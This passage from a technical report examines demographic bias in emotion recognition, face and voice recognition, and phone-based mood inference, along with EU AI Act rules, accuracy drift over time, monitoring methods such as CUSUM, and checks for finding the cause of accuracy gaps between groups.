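The sources can also overlap, as when an annotator labels a posed expression. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 761 pictures from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two popular training sets that supposedly show everyday expressions. They judged 41% of the pictures to be posed, for example because they came from films or had the plain background of a stock photo.

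### How wrong labels hide a gap or create one

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a person is angry. Let q be the share of labels that are right, and c the share of cases in which the model agrees with the label. If the model is as likely to agree with a wrong label as with a right one, its true accuracy is

a = q·c + (1 − q)(1 − c).

The second term counts the cases where the model is right because it disagrees with a wrong label. Suppose the model agrees with the labels 90% of the time in two groups, but the labels are 95% right in one group and 80% right in the other. The model's true accuracy is then 86% in the first group and 74% in the second, although a test against the labels would show no gap. This can happen when the same annotators labeled the training and test data, because the model learns their mistakes and the test counts those mistakes as correct.

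The test can also show a gap that doesn't exist. If the model is actually right 90% of the time in both groups, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes, the same arithmetic gives measured accuracies of 86% and 74%. To find out which case applies, a tester could have a second team with a different makeup relabel a sample from each group.

More varied training data won't necessarily help. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) varied the share of one race at a time in a model's training data. This had some effect on accuracy for each race, but the paper concludes that balancing the data does not by itself address the annotators' bias.

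### Anger on smiling faces

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) avoids the need for emotion labels by comparing Black and white basketball players who smiled about equally. Rhue ran 400 official NBA portraits through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. She writes in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ gave Black players anger scores twice as high as white players' scores, and Microsoft gave them contempt scores three times as high. Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward had nearly the same Face++ smile score (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but Face++ rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13%.

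With Face++, the gap persisted however broadly the players smiled, but with Microsoft it appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

The portraits allow a fair comparison because the players are similar in age, clothing and sex, and all look at the camera. But the smile scores also come from software, which may itself treat the two groups differently, and without labels the study can't show how many of the anger scores were wrong. The results are old, and Microsoft began withdrawing its emotion estimates in 2022.

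Khan and Stinson tested two research models on FairFace, a large set of photographs in which observers have labeled each person's race. They then looked at the faces that the models had classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and counted by eye how many were smiling or neutral. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the largest share of these negative classifications that could have been right.

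| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% | 21% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% | 17% |
| Black | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% | 11% |

A security guard who relied on such a model would have much less reason to believe a negative result for a Black person than for a white one. Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to classify a smiling face as negative if the person wasn't white. Their figures don't quite show this, because they give the share of negative results that were wrong, not the share of smiles that were misclassified. If the photographs of Black people included fewer truly angry or sad faces, a larger share of the negative results would be wrong even if the model misclassified smiles at the same rate for both groups. Poor exposure of dark skin,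 covered in an earlier section, may also contribute.

### Older faces

*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues) tested four commercial systems in 2019 and 2020 on FACES, a set of studio portraits of 171 adults who each posed six expressions. All four were least accurate on people aged 69 to 80, at 68% or lower. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) used the same portraits to find out why, testing five freely available models, two trained on AffectNet and three on RAF-DB. They were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the oldest group than on people aged 19 to 31.

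Some of the difficulty lies in the faces or the posing. Human raters recognized the intended expression in 85% of the young portraits and 76% of the older ones. The poster by Kim and colleagues gives a human accuracy of at least 95%, which makes the software look worse than these ratings do. Raters of every age had about the same trouble with older faces, which doesn't fit the finding in *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood* that older adults do equally well on young and older faces. A simple classifier that received only the movement of points on the face, and so no information about wrinkles, was also 8 points less accurate on older faces.

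But the models lost far more accuracy than human raters did on certain expressions. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points, when raters and models chose from the same six expressions.

| Expression | People | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −11 | −61 | −10 |
| Anger | −11 | +2 | −19 |
| Fear | −2 | 0 | −37 |
| Disgust | −13 | −1 | −31 |
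| All six | −9 | −12 | −16 |

The AffectNet models had higher average accuracy, yet they classified 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. That error may matter most in practice, since a resting face is usually neutral. A care home that used such a model to watch for low mood could get false reports of distress about residents who were just sitting still.

Wang then kept each model's learned features and retrained only the last layer, which turns them into an answer. The models were still 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces after retraining on portraits of 36 young people, but the gap was 4 points or less after retraining on 36 older people. The features therefore contained enough information to recognize older people's expressions, but the last layer was using it poorly. A shortage of examples is a plausible reason, since *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports that people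 under 16 and over 54 make up less than 5% of the pictures in common training sets. However, Wang did all the retraining and testing on the same studio portraits, so the benefit may be smaller with everyday pictures.

Errors like these can also spread into other research. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used software to label the emotions in a large collection of internet images, and found that people under 30 were underrepresented among faces labeled angry or disgusted. People may post more pictures of angry older adults, but even if they don't, the same pattern would appear if the software classified neutral older faces as angry, as Wang's models often did.

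### Multimodal models and arguing politicians

Multimodal language models can process video, sound and text together, and users can ask them to rate an emotion. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025; updated April 2026) tested several, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash and three Qwen models. The models rated emotional intensity in clips of actors and in speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, and Licht compared their ratings with the human average. The best correlation was about 0.72 for the actors but only 0.46 for the politicians. Masking the background and removing noise did not reliably help.

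Most of the models underrated men by more than they underrated women. With the actors, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated men 0.14 too low and women 0.07 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. In the speeches, four of the five main models had a smaller gap in the same direction, and the fifth had a gap in the opposite direction.

Licht's significance test makes these gaps look more certain than they are. It draws 120 random resamples of the clips and counts each as a new observation, so almost any difference would become significant with enough resampling. The usual method takes the spread of the resamples as the margin of error. By that method, three of the five gaps remain significant for the actors but only one for the politicians, and that one comes from the model with the opposite gap. The actor test included only 12 people.

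We can't be sure how much Gemini 2.5 Flash overrates women, because the human labels may also be biased. The human raters scored actresses about 0.055 higher than actors who had the same instructions. If the actresses did perform more intensely, the model exaggerated the difference by about 0.07. If they performed with the same intensity and the raters were biased, the model's error is that 0.07 plus the raters' 0.055, or about 0.12. We can't tell from the recordings which is true.

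### Does a face reveal an emotion at all?

All these tests ask whether software recognizes an expression. Many products promise to recognize the feeling behind it, which is a much stronger claim. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for six common emotions and raised three objections:

- *Limited reliability.* People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they often don't.
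- *Lack of specificity.* A scowl can also mean concentration or confusion.
- *Limited generalizability.* Researchers have not sufficiently documented how context and culture change what a face expresses.

A later study of actors supports this, finding that they portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions. Barrett concludes in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* that one expression can convey anger, happiness or something else, depending on the context.

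Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that had measured both emotion and facial expression. The intensity of a reported emotion and the intensity of its expected expression had an average correlation of 0.30, and they concluded that the emotion and the expression do not reliably occur together. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that effects of this size are larger than most in social psychology, and argues that the link would have been stronger if the analysis had included more of the relevant studies.

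Both can be right, because a link that is large by the standards of psychology may still be too weak for judging individuals. If the correlation is 0.30 and scores are normally distributed, about 22% of the people whose angry expressions are in the strongest tenth would also be among the angriest tenth, compared with 10% by chance.

Another reply comes from a study by Cowen and colleagues, which used machine learning on videos of everyday behaviour and found that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020). In an essay republished by Pocket, Barrett objects that human raters supplied the software's labels in a study of more than six million videos. If the raters assumed that a smile means joy, the software would have learned the same assumption. The study can still show that similar expressions occur at similar events, such as weddings,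 but it doesn't show what the people in the videos felt.

Software that infers emotion from expressions can be less accurate for groups in which feeling and expression are less closely linked. If 60% of angry people in one group scowl and 30% in another, software that detected every scowl would still miss 40% of the angry people in the first group and 70% in the second. If annotators also judged anger by the scowl, a test against their labels would show perfect accuracy for both groups.

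### Voices

The most recent voice results come from a September 2026 audit. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, had a speech synthesizer read the same 120 emotionally neutral sentences in 24 voices, which differed in apparent sex, age and accent. Two commercial models then had to recognize the style of speech, such as cheerful or sad:

| Model | Female-profile voices | Male-profile voices | Gap |
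|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-2 | 71.4% | 65.2% | 6.2 points |
| Google, gemini-3.1-flash-live | 73.0% | 67.9% | 5.1 points |

Because every voice read the same sentences in the same styles, differences in wording or recording equipment can't explain the gap. (Transcription errors, covered earlier, can widen such gaps in systems that also use the words.) The weak point is the label, which is the style the researchers requested from the synthesizer. If the synthesizer makes a female voice sound more clearly sad than a male one, both models will do better on female voices even if neither treats the sexes differently.

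The researchers argue that the gaps can't come only from testing a Google model on speech from a Google synthesizer, because OpenAI's model had gaps too. This rules out one explanation, but a flaw in the synthetic voices could still affect both models, since both were tested on the same ones. People who checked 8% of the recordings largely agreed on the style, but the paper doesn't report their agreement separately for male and female voices. That comparison would show whether the male voices were harder to judge.

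One openly available model's accuracy in recognizing emotion differed by 4.4 points between the sexes on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of human actors.

### Mood and depression from phone data

Observers can try to judge emotion from a face or voice, but nobody can tell a person's mood from a phone record showing that they stayed at home and unlocked the screen 80 times. Developers who use phone data therefore rely on self-reports and questionnaires for mood labels.

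Meegahapola and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, collected 329,000 self-reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. Their models used phone data to predict whether a student felt positive or negative. The best models were trained on data from a single country, including some of the user's own. Given one positive and one negative report, they ranked the two correctly 78 to 98% of the time, depending on the country, where guessing would give 50%. Models performed worse in a country that was missing from their training data, even when they were partly adjusted to each user.

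Part of the high scores may come from learning who tends to report a good mood, which is easier than detecting a change in mood. The poorer results abroad could have several causes. Daily routines differ between countries, so the same behaviour may go with a different mood. Students may also use the rating scale differently, for example if it is impolite in one country to complain. In that case the label differs even if the mood doesn't, and phone data alone can't separate the two. (How such models hold up over several years belongs to the next section.)

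Differences also occur within a country. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools that predict depression risk using smartphone sensed-behavioral data* (Adler et al., 2024) found that a model ranked some groups with depression as lower risk than healthier groups. The behaviours that predicted depression differed across demographic and socioeconomic groups.

This is a concept difference. Suppose that among people who stay at home all week, 30% of workers but only 10% of retired people are depressed. A model without data on who is retired will give everyone who stays at home the same risk, which is 20% if the groups are equally large. It then underestimates the risk for workers and overestimates it for retired people. A more accurate location sensor would not help, because the location data is already correct.

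### What the EU allows

The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition more than most other uses of sensors. It bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions.

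The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. Detecting pain or tiredness doesn't count, so the definition excludes a system that warns a drowsy driver. It also excludes software that only detects a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. An app that estimates mood from location and screen use may also fall outside the definition, depending on whether its data count as biometric.

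The Act generally classes the emotion recognition it permits as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias and document the system's accuracy. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so developers need to check which date now applies. A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analyzing them was also due to start in August 2026, with an exception for some police uses.

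The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in schools, and partly by doubts about the science. It lists three scientific shortcomings, which are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. Barrett and colleagues identified the same three in 2019.

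## How accuracy changes over time, and for whom

A model that is equally accurate for all groups at release may not stay that way. As devices, users and daily life change, accuracy can fall sharply for one group while the overall figure stays almost the same.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for a group that makes up 10% of its users, and 92% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 91.8% (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 92). A year later, accuracy has dropped to 75% for the small group and is still 92% for the others. Overall accuracy is now 90.3%, a fall of 1.5 points. An alarm set for a 2-point fall in overall accuracy would not go off, although the small group's error rate has risen from 10% to 25%.

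If only one group's accuracy changes, the change in overall accuracy is that group's share of users multiplied by its own change. To trigger an alarm set at a two-point overall drop, a group with a 10% share would have to lose 20 points, and a group with a 5% share would have to lose 40. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that performance rarely falls by the same amount in every subgroup.

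### What changes after release

Direct evidence that change over time widens gaps between demographic groups in sensor data is thin. Researchers have measured unequal effects for ageing and for face masks, which the next sections cover. For the following changes, the unequal effect is mostly supposed:

- *Sensors wear out or get replaced.* GLOBEM, a study that tracked US students through their phones and wristbands from 2018 to 2021, used two Fitbit models, according to *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), which doesn't report whether the switch affected some students more than others. A worn sensor would presumably do most harm on skin that already returns a weak signal, and people who can't afford a new device would keep a worn one longer.
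- *Software updates alter the signal.* During the heart-rate study by Mulholland and colleagues, Garmin sent out three updates and SlateSafety two, with no way to refuse them. The researchers expected no effect on their results and didn't test for one. An update that makes a device reject more poor readings would mainly affect people with weak signals. (For speech recognition there is a measured case, the newer model that did far worse on one accent.)
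- *People fall ill or have treatment.* *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that illness, medical treatment and gender-affirming voice training can all change a voice, but gives no error rates for the people affected. Someone who develops aphasia or starts to use a walking frame would presumably move from a well-served group to a badly served one.
- *Seasons change.* Tanned skin absorbs more light, and cold narrows the blood vessels. *Illuminating the Unseen* (2024) examined a model that estimated 23 school pupils' engagement from wristband and weather data. It underrated emotional engagement more in pupils who were content with the temperature than in a comparison group, by about 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The data covered only four weeks, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.
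- *The user population widens.* If the group with 75% accuracy grows from 10% to 30% of users, overall accuracy falls from 90.3% to 86.9%, although the model serves each group as well as before. Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, describe this kind of shift towards an under-represented group, but tested their method on US census and court records.

### Children's faces change fastest

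*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) followed 330 children aged 3 to 18 for up to eight years. Researchers photographed them every six months with the same type of camera and similar lighting, then compared earlier pictures with later ones. The table shows how often the software recognized a child at a threshold with a 0.1% false match rate.

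| Age at first picture | 0.5–2 years later | 2.5–4 years | 4.5–6 years | 6.5–8 years | Children in last comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 86.7% | 63.1% | 20 |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% | 95.2% | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43 |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 51 |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 39 |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 4 |

Recognition got much worse after about four years in every age group. The order of the age groups in the 6.5–8 year column is less certain. Singh and colleagues give margins of error of about 3 points for all of them, even the group of four children, so they probably treated pictures of the same child as independent. If a child's pictures tend to pass or fail together, the margin for the youngest group could be as wide as 21 points.

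Adults' faces change more slowly than children's. *Will your Doorbell Camera still recognize you as you grow old* (2023) found no noticeable effect on accuracy for age differences of up to 20 years. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) found that similarity scores fell gradually over time, by amounts that varied widely between algorithms. A system tested only on adults could therefore seem stable for years while making more and more errors on children.

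### Masks

Face masks changed the input to face recognition within weeks. In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 60 systems with volunteers at a simulated airport kiosk. Without masks, 32 systems photographed and matched at least 95% of white volunteers, and 22 did so for Black volunteers. With masks, even the best systems fell below 95% for Black volunteers but still reached it for white volunteers and other groups, according to AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021).

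Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* (2021) reports that the median system's overall success rate fell from 93% to 77% with masks. Neither article gives the masked success rates by race, so the size of the added gap is unclear. Some of the extra failures happened because the camera took no picture. The head of testing suggested that a bright white mask next to dark skin upsets the contrast that software uses to find a face.

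*Mask-up* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2024) tested 13 face recognition systems on existing photographs with masks drawn on. Eight were highly inaccurate, and the researchers found bias against people who weren't white. In one test, each system only had to match a photograph with a masked copy of itself, so real pictures taken on different days would be harder to match. The drawing software failed to find about 28% of the faces in the most diverse set, and the test left these out. If the software failed more often on some groups, the comparison between groups would be distorted.

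Developers recovered some of the lost accuracy. NIST found that some algorithms written after the pandemic began were clearly more accurate on masked faces. A second DHS test, with 601 volunteers, also found gains, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. About three-quarters of the remaining errors occurred when the system took the picture, so a better matching algorithm can't fix them.

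### Ageing voices

Speaker verification software checks whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to belong to. Researchers usually report its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *VoxAging*, collected weekly online videos of 293 people over periods of up to 17 years. The table shows the results for the 226 English speakers:

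| Group | Speakers | EER at the start | EER after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 114 | 3.54% | 4.09% |
| Women | 112 | 4.15% | 6.77% |
| Under 30 | 92 | 4.12% | 5.24% |
| 30–40 | 77 | 3.43% | 4.93% |
| 40–50 | 31 | 2.57% | 4.24% |
| 50–60 | 16 | 2.58% | 3.75% |
| Over 60 | 10 | 2.82% | 3.12% |

The gap between women and men grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points, some of the most direct evidence of a demographic gap widening over time. This pattern may not hold everywhere. Ai and colleagues cite *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (2023), which found that ageing affected women more among English speakers but men more among Finnish speakers.

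The results by age are less reliable because software estimated the speakers' ages and only ten speakers were over 60. The researchers also used face and voice recognition to decide which clips belonged to each person. This may have removed the clips in which a voice had changed most, so the true decline in accuracy could be larger.

Accuracy also fell faster for Mandarin speakers than for English speakers. With the best model on the standard benchmark, a version built for English, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 10.5% to 13.7% in four years for Mandarin speakers and from 2.9% to 3.2% for English speakers. The two sets of recordings came from different websites, so language may not be the only cause.

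The EER probably understates the problem in daily use, because it is calculated with a new threshold for each group and time span, while a real system usually keeps one threshold. In earlier research that Ai and colleagues describe, scores for genuine speakers fell over the years, while scores for impostors stayed the same. A system with a fixed threshold would therefore reject more genuine users over time.

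Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026), in *VoxKnesset*, found a similar overall decline in accuracy using speeches by members of Israel's parliament. The best model's EER rose from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years. They don't report this result by sex or age, and they warn that recording conditions probably changed too, so ageing may explain only part of the increase.

Their study also shows why comparing people of different ages is a poor way to predict how one person's voice will change. Models trained to guess age from recordings of many people detected only one or two years of ageing in a speaker, however much time had passed. Two models trained on pairs of recordings of the same person did much better and estimated about 8.5 and 10 years when the true gap was 14. Voices can also change for reasons other than biology. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports that Queen Elizabeth II's vowels moved towards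 a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s, then changed little through the 1980s.

### Four years of student phone data

A model that infers mood from phone data depends on people's routines, which can change much faster than their faces. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 497 students at the University of Washington, collected over ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year. Daily steps fell by nearly half once the pandemic began. Given one day's phone and wristband data, a simple model identified the year correctly 91% of the time. All the data came from spring, so the study can't show differences between seasons.

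The researchers tested 18 methods of detecting at least mild symptoms of depression. The method that did best within a single year had a balanced accuracy of 69% on later weeks from the same students. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, on a year left out of its training data. Even on students who took part in more than one year, it scored 49% when trained on one year and tested on another. The method that did best on a left-out year reached 55%. Such models need new testing every year, whether or not their accuracy falls more for some groups than others.

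*Illuminating the Unseen* examined eight of these methods in each of the four years, comparing students by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and whether their parents had been to college. All eight showed bias for some trait. The bias followed no consistent pattern, but there was less of it in 2020. The paper suggests that the pandemic may have outweighed the differences between groups. But 2020 also had the fewest participants (137), which makes real differences harder to detect.

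The published results don't show whether any gap grew. The main table gives no error rates by group, only values labelled as adjusted p-values. For each method, year and type of error, the five values are nearly always 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in some order, or tied at 0.03. These look like the cut-offs used to correct for multiple testing, not the adjusted p-values themselves. Six of the eight methods also had a balanced accuracy of 61% or less in every year, so a gap in their errors would reveal little about a model accurate enough to use.

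### Detecting drift with and without labels

Without labels, monitoring software can compare new inputs with those from a reference period. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, list several ways to measure the difference. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of readings at or below x. If 20% of the reference readings were at or below a certain signal strength, and 35% of new readings are, D is at least 0.15.

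New data can be compared with a fixed reference period or one that slides forward with time. Suppose signal strength falls each month by 1% of its original value, and an alarm goes off when the difference reaches 5% of that value. The alarm goes off after five months if each month is compared with the first, but never if each is compared with the month before. A short sliding window is therefore a poor choice for detecting ageing or wear. However, a fixed reference period may set off the alarm every summer because of seasonal changes.

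Changes in a model's answers can also mislead. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that when a condition becomes more common in a group but looks the same in the data, some fairness measures stay fixed, while demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive result, can change. For example, with the error rates from Apple's hypertension trial, if the share of people with hypertension rose from 20% to 40%, the share who get an alert would rise from 14% to 21%, but the false negative rate would stay the same.

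Detecting a rise in errors requires labels, so the developer has to repeat the reference measurement on a sample of users. One method for spotting a small, lasting rise is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k).

Here e_t is the number of errors in month t, and k is somewhat above the normal count. The total S grows if errors stay high, and the alarm goes off when S passes a limit. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, applies CUSUM to differences in error rates between groups. It describes this as an initial probe and notes that there is little such work on clinical models.

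### Why small groups get late or false alarms

Suppose a developer checks 100 readings a month from a group whose normal accuracy is 90%. Even with no real change, the measured accuracy varies by about 3 points (one standard error) from month to month. The table shows how often a simple alarm would go off in any one month, assuming the 100 readings come from different people.

| Alarm goes off if accuracy is | No real change | True accuracy falls to 85% | True accuracy falls to 75% |
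|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 points below normal | 20% | 75% | More than 99% |
| More than 5 points below normal | 4% | 43% | 99% |
| More than 9 points below normal | 0.2% | 11% | 90% |

With the 2-point limit, the developer would get two or three false alarms a year for each group. The 9-point limit almost never gives a false alarm, but takes about nine months on average to detect a fall to 85%. CUSUM, with k set at 12.5 errors and the alarm at a total of 10, would detect the same fall in about five months, with false alarms about as rare.

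The number of checks matters more than the method. If the developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen users each month, a group that makes up 1% of users contributes about ten, so reaching 100 takes about ten months. Choosing equal numbers from each group solves this, but the developer must then know each sampled person's group.

The sample should include people who stay in it for years as well as newcomers. Data from long-term participants can show the effects of ageing and of wear on their devices, and data from newcomers can show whether the user population has changed. The developer should also track coverage by group, since an update can lower it. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for tracking changes in data, recommends treating a sudden shift to a new period as a possible reason to recalibrate the model or validate it again. A major software update or a new sensor is also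 a good reason to check the model, even if no alarm has gone off.

### When a model adapts automatically

Retraining on recent data can restore average accuracy, but may not help every group. Motta and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants. At first, only income affected the correct decision. Later, older applicants tended to have lower incomes, and the correct decision also depended on age. A model retrained for accuracy gave age a strong negative weight, while the original gave it almost none. Retraining for accuracy made approval rates less equal, and retraining to equalize them reduced accuracy.

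Equal approval rates are a form of demographic parity. Even a perfect model would fail that test here because age affected the correct decisions, so the simulation doesn't show that retraining causes more errors for one group.

Hulcelle and colleagues propose retraining a model only when drift is harmful. Their method finds the kinds of input on which the model is often wrong and treats groups unequally, then measures whether those inputs have become more common. They also cite a comparison in which no existing method stayed fully reliable when drift within subgroups was large.

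These studies don't use sensor data, so they don't show whether automatic adaptation widens gaps in sensor-based models, but it plausibly could. Suppose a phone updates its stored record of the owner's voice after each successful match. The record stays current for users the phone recognizes easily but grows out of date for those it often rejects, which makes their matches even rarer. A developer could check for this by comparing how often each group's records are updated.

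## How to find the cause of a gap

A test can show that a model is less accurate for one group without showing why. The cause may be the sensor, the labels, the training data or a recent change, and each needs a different remedy. Six checks help to find the cause. It makes sense to check the measurements and labels first, because errors in either can distort the results of the later checks.

### Checking the sensor and the labels

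The first check is to compare the sensor with a reference measurement taken at the same time, for people in every group. This shows the sensor's systematic error and noise in each group. If either is larger in one group, that group has a measurement problem, though this may not explain the whole gap. The tester can then run the model on the reference signal, for example by giving an irregular-heartbeat detector the beat times from an ECG. If the gap disappears, the sensor was probably the cause. If it remains, the cause lies in the labels, the model or real differences between people. The reference also has to be accurate for everyone. A blood pressure cuff that is too small for a large arm reads too high, which could make a good sensor look faulty.

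The second check keeps the input the same and changes one other thing. One person can wear two devices at once, or the tester can run one recording through two versions of the software. If the results differ, the device or the software affects them. The check can rule out only the factors that stay the same. Researchers have also compared different speakers saying identical phrases, and the same people in front of different cameras.

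Third, people who can't see the original labels should relabel a random sample from each group. If the new labels disagree with the old ones much more often in one group, the old labels may have created the gap or hidden part of it. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of label error. With random errors, a model may still learn the right rule, but it looks less accurate than it is. Systematic errors, such as doctors regularly overlooking a disease in women, teach the model a wrong rule.

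Wrong labels in one group do more damage when a model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took several sets of medical images and marked a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They trained models on these labels and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where the group was hard to identify from the images, presumably because the models applied the rule they had learned from the correctly labeled group. The mislabeled group did lose accuracy where another model could easily identify the group, as with sex in chest X-rays. A tester can therefore train a model to predict the group from the sensor data and, if it succeeds, pay more attention to label errors in one group.

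### Varying the training data and the date

The fourth check is to plot the error for each group against the amount of training data from that group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found that such curves fit the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the error is 20% in both of two groups with 100 examples from each. With 400 examples it falls to 15% in one group and 17.5% in the other, and with 1,600 to 12.5% and 16.25%. The first curve is heading for 10% and the second for 15%, so more data would help both groups but widen the gap.

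A higher δ in one group means that the signal contains less information about the answer there, or that the model is too simple for that group. In the first case, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring an additional variable. When they predicted income from census data, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Such estimates are uncertain because δ is hard to determine while the curve is still falling steeply.

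Data from other groups can also help a group's accuracy. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as depending on both the amount of data from that group and the total amount of data, so it is best to vary the two separately.

A fifth test is to compare a model trained on the group alone with a shared model that has the same amount of data from that group. If the group does better alone, the shared model was a poor compromise for it. If it does worse, it was benefiting from other people's data. Chen and colleagues found in early experiments that separate models raised the error in both groups because each group lost the benefit of the other's data.

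If the group's results are poor even when a model is trained only on that group, the signal may contain too little information. Petersen and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which models trained only on women were still less accurate for women than for men on some diseases, including collapsed lungs. One possible reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the image, a problem that more X-rays of women would not solve.

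The last check compares results before and after a change, such as a software update. Seasons and users change too, so it helps to have a comparison group that hasn't received the update. Suppose the error rate for older users rises from 10% to 16% after an update, but only from 10% to 12% over the same weeks for older users who haven't received it. The update then probably accounts for about 4 of the 6 percentage points. If the company stores raw signals, it can also run old recordings through the new software, which keeps the people and the season the same.

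### Unequal noise that looks like a concept difference

A sensor problem can easily pass for a real difference between people. Take two equally large groups in which the true signal has the same average, a variance of 1, and predicts the outcome perfectly with a slope of 1. The sensor's noise has a variance of 0.25 in the first group and 1 in the second. Khani and Liang give the formulas needed to work out what happens. If the noise has variance v, the best slope for a group on its own is

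b = 1 / (1 + v),

and any slope b gives an average squared error of

(1 − b)² + b²v.

Noise flattens the slope because extreme readings are often partly due to chance, so the best prediction stays closer to the average. The best slope is 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A shared model has to use the average noise, 0.625, so its slope is about 0.62.

| | Error, first group | Error, second group |
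|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One shared model, after reducing the second group's noise to 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A tester who sees only the recordings would find slopes of 0.8 and 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that the true signal means something different in each group. Separate models for each group reduce both errors a little but widen the gap slightly, from 0.284 to 0.300. Only a better measurement removes the gap. More training data would not help, because these figures already assume an unlimited amount.

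The first check would find the cause quickly. With reference measurements from 30 people in each group and normally distributed noise, the two estimated noise variances would have standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.26, so a true difference of 0.75 would usually be detectable.

### Changed inputs or a changed relation

Several methods try to divide a loss of accuracy between its causes by calculation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the data a model learned from with the data it meets in use, and the same formula works for two groups. Let L₁(x) and L₂(x) be the model's average error at reading x in each group, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over each group's readings. E_S is an average over a "shared" set of readings that are common in both groups. The gap is then

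E₂[L₂] − E₁[L₁] = (E_S[L₁] − E₁[L₁]) + E_S[L₂ − L₁] + (E₂[L₂] − E_S[L₂]).

The middle term compares the groups at the same readings, so it measures the effect of differences in how readings relate to answers. The first and last terms measure the effect of differences in the readings themselves. The first is large if the second group has more of the readings that are difficult even in the first group. The last is large if the model does badly on readings that are rare in the first group.

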